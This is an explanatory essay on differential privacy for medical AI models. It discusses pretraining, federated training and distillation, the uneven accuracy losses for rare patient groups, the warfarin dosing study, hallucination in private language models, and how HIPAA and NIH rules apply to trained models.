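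Local differential privacy is for patients who don't trust whoever collects their data. A hospital already holds its patients' records, so it can fit the model to the real data and add noise only to the results. When Fukuyama and colleagues did this, prediction accuracy stayed close to normal at ε = 5 and above.

They also report that more than half of the significant findings disappeared even at ε = 1,000, which is hard to believe. They scaled the noise to the largest change that removing one patient would make to a result, and that change is normally no larger than the result's standard error, the usual measure of its uncertainty. At ε = 1,000, the noise should be at most a few hundredths of a standard error, enough to overturn only borderline findings. The problem may be in how they recalculated significance after adding noise.

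### Starting from pretrained weights

The most effective way to make a strict budget workable is to reduce how much the model has to learn from the private data. Tramèr and Boneh (2020) argue that differentially private learning needs either better features or much more data. A model that already detects features such as edges, shapes and organs needs only small adjustments to recognise a disease, so it can reach its best accuracy in fewer noisy steps.

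Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, tested how much the choice of pretraining data matters. They trained an image network with 49.5 million parameters on five collections of chest X-rays, 591,884 images in all. The task was to recognise four abnormalities (a collapsed lung area, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and pneumonia) or the absence of any finding. They compared five sets of starting weights:

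- **Random:** no pretraining.
- **ImageNet:** pretraining on everyday photographs with labels.
- **DINOv3:** pretraining without labels on about 1.7 billion images from the web.
- **X-ray:** pretraining on 153,255 labelled chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a research collection from a US hospital.
- **Private X-ray:** the same pretraining on MIMIC-CXR, but with DP at ε = 7.93.

The team then trained each version on each collection without DP and with each of four privacy budgets. VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection with 12,000 training images, was the smallest and showed the widest differences. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the five labels.

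| Starting weights | VinDr-CXR, ε ≤ 1 | VinDr-CXR, no DP | Average of five collections, ε ≤ 1 | Average of five collections, no DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.2% | 51.5% | 52.1% | 63.9% |
| ImageNet | 59.4% | 88.5% | 66.8% | 84.6% |
| DINOv3 | 77.9% | 90.2% | 73.2% | 85.7% |
| Private X-ray | 85.4% | 87.2% | 77.2% | 84.4% |
| X-ray | 90.5% | 94.3% | 82.1% | 87.1% |

Without DP, the four pretrained versions had averages less than 3 points apart. At ε ≤ 1, the gap between ImageNet and X-ray pretraining widened to 15 points on average and 31 points on VinDr-CXR. A hospital that compared starting weights without DP could easily pick the wrong ones for training with DP. Loosening the budget narrowed the gap on VinDr-CXR, but even at ε ≤ 9 the ImageNet version reached only 76.4%, well below the X-ray version's score at ε ≤ 1.

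The rise from 52.2% to 90.5% overstates how much pretraining helps private learning. The model with random weights did no better on VinDr-CXR without DP, so the noise did not cause its failure. The X-ray version had already learned to recognise the same five labels and kept the final layer that predicted them, so it began as a working classifier. In seven of the 100 private runs, a version with X-ray pretraining did best after a single pass through the new data. A hospital that wants to detect a disease missing from the pretraining labels should expect a smaller benefit.

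In another test from the same study, the team trained a model without DP on the other four collections and tested it on VinDr-CXR. It scored 90.1%, almost the same as the model trained privately on VinDr-CXR, so the hospital may not need to train on its own patients' data. Using the outside model would put none of the Vietnamese patients' data at risk, but it would leave the patients in the other collections without a DP guarantee.

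A poor match between collections can remove the advantage of X-ray weights. The team held out a German collection of mostly intensive-care X-rays, trained on the other four collections at ε ≤ 1, and tested on the German one. ImageNet weights gave 67.4% and X-ray weights 66.2%. The MIMIC-CXR images came from emergency-department patients. The comparison has other weaknesses. The team trained each version only once per setting and used a lower learning rate (a smaller step size) for the two X-ray versions under DP. The privacy unit was also a single X-ray, not a patient.

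Pretraining also makes it possible to train only part of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, which in this study had about 2.2 million parameters, compared with 49.5 million in the full network. By the formula σC√d / B, this makes the noise vector almost five times shorter. LoRA recovered about half of the accuracy lost to privacy, raising the X-ray version's score at ε ≤ 1 from 90.5% to 92.5% on VinDr-CXR and from 78.0% to 81.0% on CheXpert, a large American collection.

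Adjusting only the final layer, which trains even fewer parameters (3,845) than LoRA, usually beat training the whole network but gained about half as much as LoRA on average. The noise vector is shorter, but that can't make up for the model being too inflexible to fit the new data. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that extra parameters do no harm if the gradients lie mostly in a few directions, so the number of parameters alone doesn't determine the loss of accuracy.

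Some standard parts of a network also need replacing. Many image models use batch normalisation, which rescales each image using the others in its batch and so mixes patients' data before clipping can limit each person's influence. Mohammadi and colleagues found that group normalisation, which rescales each image on its own, was the most common replacement and worked well across different tasks.

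### Larger batches

The evidence for very large batches, which guides to private training often recommend, is mixed. *Three Tools for Practical Differential Privacy* (2018) trained small image classifiers at ε = 20. Raising the batch size from 128 to 1,024 increased accuracy from 61.6% to 66.9% when the learning rate rose in proportion. With the original learning rate, accuracy fell to 47.2%, because the larger batches meant fewer steps and each was too small.

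Tramèr and Boneh argue that batch size matters little if the number of passes through the data stays fixed and the learning rate rises in proportion to the batch size. Suppose one step with a batch four times as large replaces four small steps. The larger batch samples each patient more often, which requires about twice as much noise in the sum. The noise from the four small steps also adds up to about twice the noise from one of them, because it partly cancels out. The total movement and the total noise are therefore about the same in both cases.

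Both results can be right. The trade holds when σ is large, as it usually is under strict budgets. When σ is well below 2, which is common with loose budgets and small batches, ε rises steeply as σ falls, and larger batches let the hospital raise σ out of that range. Larger batches are likely to help less if the hospital already uses heavy noise.

Testing large batches also takes a lot of computing. *TAN Without a Burn* found that training with a small batch predicts the result with a much larger one if the ratio σ/B stays the same. On ImageNet, this cut the computing needed to find good settings by a factor of 128. The small trial runs have little noise and therefore a weak privacy guarantee, so a hospital should do them on public images and use its patients' data only in the final run.

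McKenna, Huang and colleagues at Google studied the limits of this approach in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025). They trained language models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at different noise levels, then calculated how best to use a given amount of computing power, data and privacy budget. They found that the batch size, the number of people and ε need to grow together, because increasing only one soon stops helping. With 100 million people and ε = 1, more computing power brought almost no further benefit once the model had about 114 million parameters.

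For a model with a billion parameters, they suggest data from about a billion people and an ε of about 10. These figures are predictions, since all their actual runs used batches of 1,024 and general English text rather than clinical notes. Even so, they rule out training a large language model from scratch on one hospital's records with a strict budget, so the hospital will have to start from an existing model.

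### More patients through joint training

A hospital with too few patients can join others in federated training. Suppose ten hospitals, each with 2,000 patients, train a model together. At the same sampling rate, a batch now holds about 1,000 patients. If a trusted server adds the noise once to the combined gradients, the length of the noise falls from 10 to 1.

If the hospitals don't trust the server, each can add full-strength noise to its own update before sending it. The sum of ten independent noise vectors is about √10, or 3.2, times as long as one of them, so the noise in the average has a length of 3.2. That is still better than training alone, but about three times the noise with a trusted server.

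Secure aggregation can remove most of the extra noise. This cryptographic method, as *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence* explains, lets the server see only the combined update. With ten hospitals, each can then add about a third of the full amount of noise, because the ten shares together are enough to protect the total. But this works only if every hospital adds its share. If nine secretly left theirs out and worked together, the tenth hospital's patients would have only about a third of the intended noise.

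*Recovering Clinical Utility Under Differential Privacy* (2026) used federated training on several heart-disease datasets, with an adaptive method for combining the updates. With ε at about 1.2, the F1 score fell only from 79.5% to 78.1%, and with ε between 2 and 4 it stayed within 0.5% of the original score. This shows that a strict budget doesn't always ruin a federated model. Before relying on this result, other hospitals should check that ε covers all of a patient's records over the full training run.

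Adding patients from other hospitals doesn't always help as much as adding the same number of similar patients. The hospitals' scanners, patients and labelling habits may differ, in which case their gradients partly cancel out. The partners also receive the model repeatedly during training, so the usual assumption that an attacker sees every intermediate version is realistic here, though it looks pessimistic for a hospital training alone. A patient who has attended two of the hospitals counts as two units unless someone links the records.

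### Distillation and synthetic notes

A hospital can also train a large private model first and then use that model's output to train the one it will deploy, without increasing ε.

Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, compared two versions of this idea with direct private training. The task was to read a hospital discharge summary and assign diagnosis codes from ICD-9, an international classification of diseases. They used 44,778 training notes from MIMIC-III, an intensive-care collection, and its 50 most common codes. All the final models had a billion parameters, and there were four training methods:

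- **Direct:** Train the final model on the real notes with DP-SGD.
- **Synthetic notes:** Train a model with 3 billion parameters privately to write artificial notes for given codes, then train the final model on those notes.
- **Distillation:** Privately train two 3-billion-parameter "teachers", each with half the budget. One writes artificial notes and the other scores every code for each note. The final model, the "student", learns to reproduce the scores.
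- **No DP:** Train the final model on the real notes without clipping or noise.

| Method | F1 at ε = 2 | F1 at ε = 4 | F1 at ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.304 |
| Synthetic notes | 0.220 | 0.228 | 0.222 |
| Distillation | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.330 |

The model without DP had an F1 score of 0.521, and the best private model reached only 63% of that. Across the 50 codes, the distilled model at ε = 6 made about 11 wrong decisions per note, compared with about five for the model without DP. Neither could replace a human coder, and checking the private model's output would take much more work.

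Distillation probably helps because the teacher's scores show which diagnoses were nearly as likely as the chosen ones, information that a plain list of codes leaves out. The larger teachers also seem to tolerate noise better. The student slightly outperformed its teacher at ε = 4 and 6. At ε = 2, direct training did better than distillation because each teacher had a budget of only 1 and had learned too little to train a good student. Distillation took 38 to 49 hours of training, compared with 5 to 10 for the direct method.

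The synthetic notes gave an F1 score of about 0.22 at every budget, so relaxing privacy didn't help. Dufour and Duncan blame the quality of the text, which lacked the variety of real notes and missed clinical details even for the most common diagnoses. The hospital can share synthetic notes or train any number of models on them, but this is of little use if the notes don't contain what those models need to learn.

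The notes in this experiment were cut to 512 tokens, which may have hidden some diagnoses from every model. The clipping protected individual notes rather than whole patients. Dufour and Duncan's membership attacks did no better than guessing against the private models, but they did only slightly better than guessing against the model without DP (AUROC 0.565), so they are too weak to show that ε = 6 is as safe as ε = 2.

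### Is the pretraining data really public?

Pretraining reduces the accuracy lost to privacy partly because the guarantee doesn't cover the pretraining data. When a hospital fine-tunes an existing model at ε = 1, that budget covers only the patients in the fine-tuning data. Florian Tramèr and colleagues objected to this practice in 2022. McKenna and colleagues cite their concern that language models learn from internet text that people never agreed to contribute. For example, someone who described an illness on a public forum may not have expected a model to repeat it.

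The objection is stronger when the pretraining data are medical. MIMIC-CXR is available only to researchers who complete training and sign an agreement not to share access or try to identify anyone. Treating it as public because it is outside the hospital would ignore the patients whose X-rays it contains. The model pretrained on X-rays performed best in Tayebi Arasteh's study, but nothing limits how much it might reveal about its 153,255 pretraining images.

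Pretraining the X-ray version with DP lowered its average AUROC by about 5 points at every budget, but it still beat ImageNet in all 20 private comparisons and DINOv3 in 18 of them. A developer could therefore release one privately pretrained model for many hospitals to adapt. The pretraining patients would have limited protection, however, because a budget of 7.93 per image guarantees almost nothing about membership.

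Tramèr's group also questioned whether the usual tests of private learning reliably show how well it works on sensitive tasks. Those tests often pretrain on one set of everyday photographs and fine-tune on another, so the "private" task closely resembles the public one. The X-ray results support this criticism. Private models often come close to normal accuracy on everyday photographs, but the ImageNet version lost an average of 18 points on chest X-rays at ε ≤ 1. A hospital with an unusual kind of scan, or an agency with reports full of code names, may find no public data similar enough to help.

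The hospital should also check whether its own patients are in the pretraining data. If it once contributed their X-rays to a research collection, a model pretrained on that collection may already have memorised them. A fine-tuning budget of ε = 1 limits only the privacy loss from fine-tuning, so those patients could still be exposed however strict the budget is.

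## Who bears the loss: small patient groups, wrong doses and false statements

When DP lowers a model's average score by two points, every patient may get slightly worse predictions, or most may see no change while a few get predictions that are nearly useless. A hospital can't tell which has happened from the average alone. Uneven losses are a particular risk with DP because clipping and noise both interfere most with learning from a few unusual patients.

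### Why unusual cases lose more

A model usually makes its largest errors on cases unlike the rest of its training data. Large errors produce large gradients, so clipping shortens the gradients of unusual cases the most.

Suppose 1% of a hospital's records show a rare lung disease and 50% show a common finding, such as fluid around the lungs. A batch of 500 records then contains about five with the disease and 250 with the common finding. Partway through training, the model handles the common finding well, so each of those records has a gradient of length 0.5. It still gets the rare disease badly wrong, so each record with the disease has a gradient of length 5. For simplicity, assume the gradients in each group all point the same way.

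Without clipping, the common finding moves the sum of gradients by 125 and the rare disease moves it by 25. With the clipping length C set to 1, the common finding still contributes 125, but the rare disease contributes 5. If the noise multiplier is 4, noise typically moves the sum by about 4 in any given direction. The common finding's contribution is about 31 times the size of the noise, while the rare disease's is only slightly larger than the noise. About one batch in eight contains two or fewer records of the disease, and in those batches the noise is typically at least twice the signal.

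Raising C to 5 would leave the rare gradients intact, but the noise grows with C. The noise would typically be about 20 and the rare signal 25, the same ratio as before. The common signal would be only six times the noise, so the model would also learn the common finding less well.

Overall accuracy hardly changes when a model gets worse at detecting a rare disease. If about 1% of patients have the disease, a model that misses every case loses at most about one percentage point. Measuring detection of the disease separately helps only if the test set is large. A test set of 1,000 records would contain about ten cases, so a fall from nine detected to six could easily be chance.

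Xu and Chen (2026) proved a more general version of this for a small image network in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*. Their upper limit on a group's error contains a privacy term that grows as the group's share of the data shrinks, as clipping removes more of its gradients, and as its distinguishing features become fainter relative to the noise. These factors multiply, so a group with half the share and features half as strong has four times the privacy term. Private training may therefore reduce accuracy less for a rare disease with unmistakable signs than for a more common one with subtle signs. The proof covers only a simple network and idealised images, so it is more reliable for predicting which groups will lose accuracy than how much they will lose.

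*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) traces the experimental evidence of unequal accuracy loss to 2019, when Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that DP reduced accuracy more for underrepresented groups in tasks such as classifying faces. Later studies found the same effect with loose privacy budgets, and even in overrepresented groups if their gradients were larger. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026), private training preserved accuracy for majority groups but reduced it to near zero for some small groups.

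### Two medical studies with different answers

Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) gave the early warning for medicine in *Chasing Your Long Tails*. They trained models on the records of 21,877 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III and on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They trained each model without DP, with very little noise, and with enough noise to give a strict or moderate budget.

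| Task | Model | AUROC, no DP | AUROC, very loose budget | AUROC, smaller budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | Logistic regression | 82% | 76% (ε = 350,000) | 60% (ε = 3.54) |
| Death in intensive care | Neural network | 79% | 59% (ε = 159,000) | 53% (ε = 2.65) |
| Stay of more than three days | Logistic regression | 69% | 66% (ε = 350,000) | 60% (ε = 3.54) |
| Stay of more than three days | Neural network | 67% | 63% (ε = 159,000) | 61% (ε = 2.65) |
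| Need for a drug to raise blood pressure | Logistic regression | 90% | 87% (ε = 16.3 million) | 77% (ε = 0.94) |
| Need for a drug to raise blood pressure | Neural network | 88% | 86% (ε = 59.5 million) | 68% (ε = 0.66) |
| 14 diseases on chest X-rays | Neural network | 84% | 51% (ε = 174,000) | 49% (ε = 0.84) |

The largest losses were in predicting deaths and detecting diseases on X-rays, where positive cases are rare. Yet on four standard measures of fairness, DP barely changed the gaps between Black and white patients in intensive care, or between men and women in the X-ray data. Suriyakumar and colleagues think this is because the private models performed so poorly for everyone, as a model that guesses treats all groups alike.

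They therefore used influence functions to see whose records shaped the predictions. These functions estimate how much a training patient's record raises or lowers the model's error on a particular test patient. In the logistic regression predicting deaths, the most helpful records without DP came from patients who had died. At ε = 3.54, they came from survivors, who were the large majority. For Black test patients, the most helpful group changed from Black patients to white patients.

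This is weaker evidence of harm than it may seem. The average influence of Black patients' records on Black test patients fell from 0.44 to 0.12, but individual values varied by far more than that. At ε = 3.54, the average influence of white patients' records on Black test patients was negative, which is hard to reconcile with calling those records the most helpful. The analysis suggests that DP can shift influence towards the majority, but it doesn't show that Black patients received worse predictions than white patients as a result.

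A later German study was much more encouraging. In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) trained a model to recognise eight findings in 193,311 chest X-rays from 45,016 patients. The average AUROC fell from 89.7% without DP to 87.4% at ε = 7.9 and 84.0% at ε = 0.5. The losses were similar for men and women and differed only modestly by age.

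| Patients | Share of training images | No DP | ε = 7.89 | ε = 0.54 | ε = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 83.1% |
| Men | 65.6% | 89.5% | 87.1% | 83.6% | 82.7% |
| Women | 34.4% | 90.1% | 87.7% | 84.6% | 83.9% |
| Under 30 | 2.8% | 91.6% | 89.7% | 86.4% | 86.5% |
| 30 to 59 | 27.6% | 91.0% | 89.0% | 86.0% | 85.2% |
| 60 to 69 | 24.0% | 89.7% | 87.3% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
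| 70 to 79 | 31.8% | 88.7% | 86.3% | 82.7% | 81.7% |
| 80 and over | 13.8% | 88.2% | 85.5% | 82.2% | 81.3% |

Patients under 30 were by far the smallest age group, yet they lost the least at the strictest budget (5.2 points, compared with 7.1 for people in their seventies). Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that younger patients' X-rays are easier to read because they can cooperate better during the scan and have fewer other conditions.

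Difficulty also seemed to matter more than rarity for the eight findings. At ε = 7.89, the loss ranged from 1.6 points for fluid around the right lung to 3.8 for congestion, and it barely correlated with the number of examples. Findings that the ordinary model struggled with tended to lose more, but that correlation was only 0.44, which could easily be chance with eight findings.

The two studies differ partly because Suriyakumar's X-ray model did so badly, with an AUROC of 51% even at ε = 174,000, a budget too large to guarantee any privacy. Ziller's team later found almost no loss of performance at very large budgets, so the poor result was probably due more to how Suriyakumar's team trained the model than to the privacy protection. Suriyakumar's network had been pretrained on everyday photographs, while Ziller's team used a small network suited to private training and pretrained it on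 210,652 other chest X-rays.

The German team's second dataset lacked those advantages. It had 975 training scans, from patients with and without pancreatic cancer, and the team had no pretrained weights for it. AUROC fell from 99.7% without DP to 99.3% at ε = 8, 95.6% at ε = 1.06 and 86.8% at ε = 0.29. Without DP, accuracy was nearly equal across four age groups. At ε = 0.29, accuracy was 9 points higher for the youngest quarter than for other patients, and almost 10 points lower for the second-oldest quarter. Each group had only about 80 test patients, so these figures are rough, but a gap that large would matter in a clinic.

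The German study didn't compare ethnic groups, so neither dataset can answer the question Suriyakumar's team raised about Black patients. Its X-ray privacy budget also protects each image separately, and the average patient had more than four, so protecting whole patients might produce larger gaps.

### What the fairness results depend on

A hospital's choice of measure can also affect whether DP appears to widen the gap between groups. Demelius and colleagues tested six non-medical datasets, mostly at ε = 5. In one, used to predict income, DP widened the gap in accuracy between men and women but not the gap in AUROC. This can happen because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks people, whereas accuracy also depends on the cut-off for a positive result. If training shifts one group's scores downwards, the ranking within that group may stay the same while more of its members fall below the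 cut-off and, in a screening programme, are told they are healthy.

An earlier study suggested that the gap largely disappears if developers choose training settings specifically for DP instead of reusing those from an ordinary model. Demelius and colleagues found that choosing settings this way often improves the balance of accuracy and fairness but doesn't reliably close the gap.

Other researchers have changed the clipping itself. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) replaces the sharp cut-off with a smoother one. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) lets the clipping length adjust during training but sets a minimum, because too short a length would suppress most of what unusual cases contribute. This improved accuracy for the worst-served class. The same paper argues that group privacy, which Suriyakumar's team had blamed for the lost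 influence, doesn't explain unequal accuracy, because the group guarantee weakens too quickly as the group grows.

There is little medical evidence on how DP affects different patient groups. Only five of the 74 studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed compared groups, and three of those came from Tayebi Arasteh's team. In one of the three, which used recordings of disordered speech, DP harmed some age groups more than others. Most studies also looked at age and sex separately, which could hide a large loss among, say, older women.

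### The warfarin study

An inaccurate model can physically harm patients if doctors use it to choose drug doses. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) estimated this harm for warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Two genes explain much of the difference, so a model that uses a patient's genetic data can suggest a better starting dose.

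The team trained a simple linear model on 2,644 patients and kept another 853 for testing. Their attacker had the model and knew a patient's usual warfarin dose, along with basic facts such as age, race, height and weight. To infer which variant of the VKORC1 gene the patient carried, the attacker tried each variant in the model and picked the one that best fitted the known dose, allowing for how common each variant is. The attacker was right up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for the best guess without the model.

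The team then trained private models at ε = 0.25, 1, 5, 20 and 100 and simulated a 90-day clinical trial based on a real one. The trial compared three ways of choosing the starting dose: the standard fixed dose of 10 milligrams a day, the ordinary genetic model and a private genetic model. The simulation then adjusted each patient's dose at clinic visits according to how quickly their blood clotted. The team converted the clotting results into risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

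At ε = 1 or less, the attacker could no longer predict the gene accurately from the private linear model. But at ε = 5 or less, patients dosed by a private model faced risks up to 26% higher than patients on the fixed dose. The private models were better than the fixed dose only at ε = 20 or more, where the attack worked again. None of the tested budgets both stopped the attack and kept patients as safe as the fixed dose, which reveals nothing about anyone's genes.

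A year later, *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) showed that much of this harm came from the way noise was added. The original method added noise to the formula that training minimises, while Wu's team added it to the finished linear model's coefficients. Unlike a neural network, a suitably constrained linear model has a known limit on how far one patient's data can move the coefficients, so a little noise is enough to protect privacy. On the same data, the new models were almost as accurate as the non-private model even at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.2, their average squared error was 1.82, compared with 22.57 for the old method. The simulated risks of stroke, bleeding and death were also much lower.

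However, the better model was also more useful to the attacker, who identified the gene 45% of the time at ε = 0.2, compared with 35% for the old method. Blind guessing is also right about 35% of the time, so the old method seems to have stopped the attack mainly by failing to learn how the gene affects the dose.

The original study is therefore poor evidence that a strict budget must harm patients, but it does show what goes wrong when someone uses ε to block an inference that DP doesn't cover. As with the smoker's X-ray, the guess works even for a patient who was never in the training data, and blocking it destroys the link between gene and dose that doctors need. DP can remove the extra risk to people in the training data. The attack on the ordinary model was about 4 percentage points more accurate for them than for others, but at ε = 1 or less, Fredrikson and colleagues found no discernible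 difference between the two groups.

Patients may still object to having their genes guessed, whether or not differential privacy counts it as a breach. Wu and colleagues leave open how much weight that objection deserves. When privacy and accuracy conflict this directly, Fredrikson and colleagues suggest restricting access to the model.

### False statements in private language models

A language model that fails to learn a fact during private training may state a false one in its place. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* using GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. Its original training data contains nothing from after 2020, so the team could fine-tune it on newer Wikipedia articles that it had never seen. They used 20,355 articles, including 124 on AI and 231 on science for testing,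 and protected each 512-token passage as one record. They then gave the model a title, asked it to write the article, and used software to check each claim against the real article.

| Model | Supported claims, AI articles | Supported claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

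Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DP lowered the share of supported claims by between 2.5 and 6 percentage points. The drop was modest, but it eliminated most or all of the gain from fine-tuning. Every result was statistically significant except the one for AI articles at ε = 16.

The difference looked larger when five computer science students rated claims from a sample of the AI articles by hand. Among articles that the software had scored at 50% or more, the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims but only 32% of those from the model with ε = 16. The share of claims that were true, whether or not the source mentioned them, fell from 51% to 43%.

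The team also tested VaultGemma, which was pretrained with a privacy budget of ε = 2. Its share of supported claims was 43.2% on the AI articles and 39.5% on the science articles, compared with 51.9% and 50.4% for a similar model without DP. The science articles were probably in VaultGemma's training data, yet it did no better on them than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that predates them.

Ramesh and colleagues think that noise makes a model less certain about which word comes next, so it spreads probability over more words, including wrong ones. In a separate experiment, they trained GPT-2, a small model, on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, repeating each fact up to 60 times in every pass through the data. Without DP, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it, and at ε = 13 or below the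 model learned none of them, even after 900 repetitions over the whole run.

A hospital would want some of this, because a private model shouldn't learn that a particular patient has HIV. But the model may also fail to learn which antibiotic the hospital's specialists prefer for a rare infection, if only a few notes mention it, and then confidently name another drug. Catching the mistake takes doctors' time, and if they miss it, a patient may get the wrong treatment.

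The study used encyclopedia articles, and none of its models had extra training to express uncertainty, so the size of the effect in clinical notes is unknown. Private fine-tuning did not significantly impair GPT-J's recall of facts it had already learned. This favours starting with a model that has learned medicine from public text and using private notes mainly to teach it the hospital's style. The results may matter less for a model that summarises a patient's chart, because the chart supplies the facts, but the team didn't test this.

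A hospital can't rely on perplexity, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text, to detect factual errors, so someone has to check the facts directly. On many of the science topics, the private model had better perplexity than the ordinary one, even though it got fewer facts right on average.

### Whose interests should count?

DP protects the people whose records are in the training data, while accuracy benefits the patients the model later helps to treat. Some patients belong to both groups, and Knolle's ECG experiments suggest that patient-level DP can make predictions safer for those who return. But many people in the training data will never benefit from the model, and most future patients contributed no data to it.

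Privacy and accuracy conflict most for patients with unusual conditions. These patients are often the easiest to identify when a model is trained without DP, as Knolle's attacks showed, and among the most likely to get a worse prediction when it is trained with DP. A hospital could give them a looser budget so that the model learns more from their records, but this would weaken protection for the people who need it most.

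Suriyakumar and colleagues reject that option because it could deepen minority patients' mistrust of medicine. They note that Black mothers in the United States die in childbirth at three times the rate of white mothers. They consider it unethical to make patients choose between a model that might reveal a past abortion and one that gives them worse care. The choice is unfair, but a hospital may have no better option unless it finds more data, improves its training method or keeps the model private.

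Missed tumours and privacy leaks are difficult to weigh against each other because only the missed tumours are easy to measure before release. A hospital can count how many extra tumours a private model misses in a test set, but it can't count leaks that haven't happened yet. If doctors rely on the model, missed tumours are certain to affect someone, whereas an attack may never happen.

Supporters of strong privacy reply that it helps future patients too, because people who distrust a system withhold their data. Patients sometimes hide stigmatised conditions, such as mental illness or sexually transmitted disease. If half the people with the rare lung disease refused to share their records, its signal in each batch would fall by half, and the model would get worse for people with the disease.

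Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also expect DP to encourage data sharing, but neither they nor Suriyakumar's team tested whether a DP guarantee changes anyone's decision. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite research showing that patients often don't mind doctors or researchers seeing their records, and describe more concern about companies that could link the data to other information. Trust is therefore a stronger reason to use DP for a model that a company will receive than for one that stays inside a hospital. It is little help in choosing between ε = 1 and ε = 8, since few patients would know the difference when deciding whether to share their records.

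## Meeting health-data law and the rules of data custodians

None of the main health-data laws in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires DP or sets a value of ε. Most of them depend on how likely someone is to identify a patient, and the data holder has to show that this is unlikely. A hospital that trains a model with DP therefore has to convert its ε into a risk that a regulator would recognise. Some rules would let the hospital publish the same model even if it were trained without noise, while others would stop it from sharing the model however small ε is.

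### HIPAA's two routes

HIPAA, the main US law on health information, restricts how hospitals and insurers disclose records that identify patients. These restrictions don't apply to records that a hospital has de-identified by either of the two methods allowed under the law.

Under HIPAA's Safe Harbor method, the hospital removes 18 listed identifiers. These include names and all dates directly related to a person, according to Hunton's *HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify Protected Health Information*, a law firm's summary of the official guidance. The hospital must also not know of any way to identify someone from what remains. HIPAA then doesn't limit what anyone trains on the data or publishes, so ε has no legal role. That may be reasonable for chest X-rays, but it is riskier for clinical notes, because someone has to find every identifier in free text. Safe Harbor also doesn't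 protect against an attacker who already holds a patient's record. The MIMIC-IV records in the Imperial College audit had been de-identified this way, and the model still retained a little information about individual patients.

An ε could matter under the other method, Expert Determination. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *HIPAA Expert Determination De-Identification Method* (2019), an expert in accepted statistical methods must find a "very small" risk that an "anticipated recipient" could use the information, alone or with other reasonably available information, to identify someone it describes. The expert must also document the analysis. The US health department (HHS) describes this as a way to disclose health information "in any form", which seems broad enough to cover a model's weights, though the rule doesn't mention them.

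HHS has never said how small "very small" is. Its guidance, as Hunton quotes it, gives "no explicit numerical level of identification risk". An expert who relies on DP therefore has to defend a risk threshold as well as an ε. One approach is to rearrange the belief formula used earlier for the insurer and the HIV clinic. Suppose a recipient starts with a belief p that a certain patient is in the training data, and the expert wants that belief to stay at or below r after the recipient has studied the model. Ignoring δ, the largest budget that guarantees this is

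ε = ln[ r(1 − p) / (p(1 − r)) ]

Here are the results if the expert sets r at 10%:

| Recipient's starting belief | Largest ε |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.0 |
| 1% | 2.4 |
| 5% | 0.75 |

The 10% is only an illustration, and many experts would want a lower figure. If r is 1%, the largest ε in the top row falls to 4.6, and no useful budget works for the other two recipients because they already start at 1% or more. The tighter calculations of Kulynych and colleagues would allow somewhat larger budgets in each case.

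The choice of p, the recipient's starting belief, depends on who is expected to receive the model. A hospital that sends its model to one university under a contract might defend a p of 1 in 10,000. If it posts the weights online, the recipients include patients' employers and former partners, some of whom will already have strong suspicions. HIPAA requires less protection than DP provides, because it covers only outside information that is reasonably available, while DP covers attackers with any outside information.

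The expert also has to decide what counts as identifying someone. A person who uses the model to confirm that a neighbour attended an HIV clinic has, on a natural reading, identified her. Imaging results from Ziller's team suggest that an expert who counted only reconstructed records could approve a far larger ε. HIPAA doesn't settle this question for AI models, so the expert's report should state which attack its figure covers.

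Hunton adds that a determination does not expire but may need review as technology and social conditions change. With differential privacy, the usual reason for review would be a second model trained on the same patients' data, rather than a better attack.

### A ban that noise doesn't lift

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) controls access to large collections of human genomic data. Researchers must apply for access and agree not to pass the data on. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (March 2025) applied that agreement to generative AI. NIH regards a generative model trained on the controlled data, including its parameters, as a derivative of the data. Approved users may build such models if NIH has approved that use. They may share the models only with collaborators who are also approved users, and may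 not keep them after the project closes.

The notice contains no exception for DP, so a model with ε = 0.1 is under the same ban as one trained without noise. Two months later, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) described the ban as a temporary pause and invited advice on which privacy technologies reduce memorisation and leakage, including leakage through membership inference. Under the March notice, the restrictions last until NIH issues further guidance.

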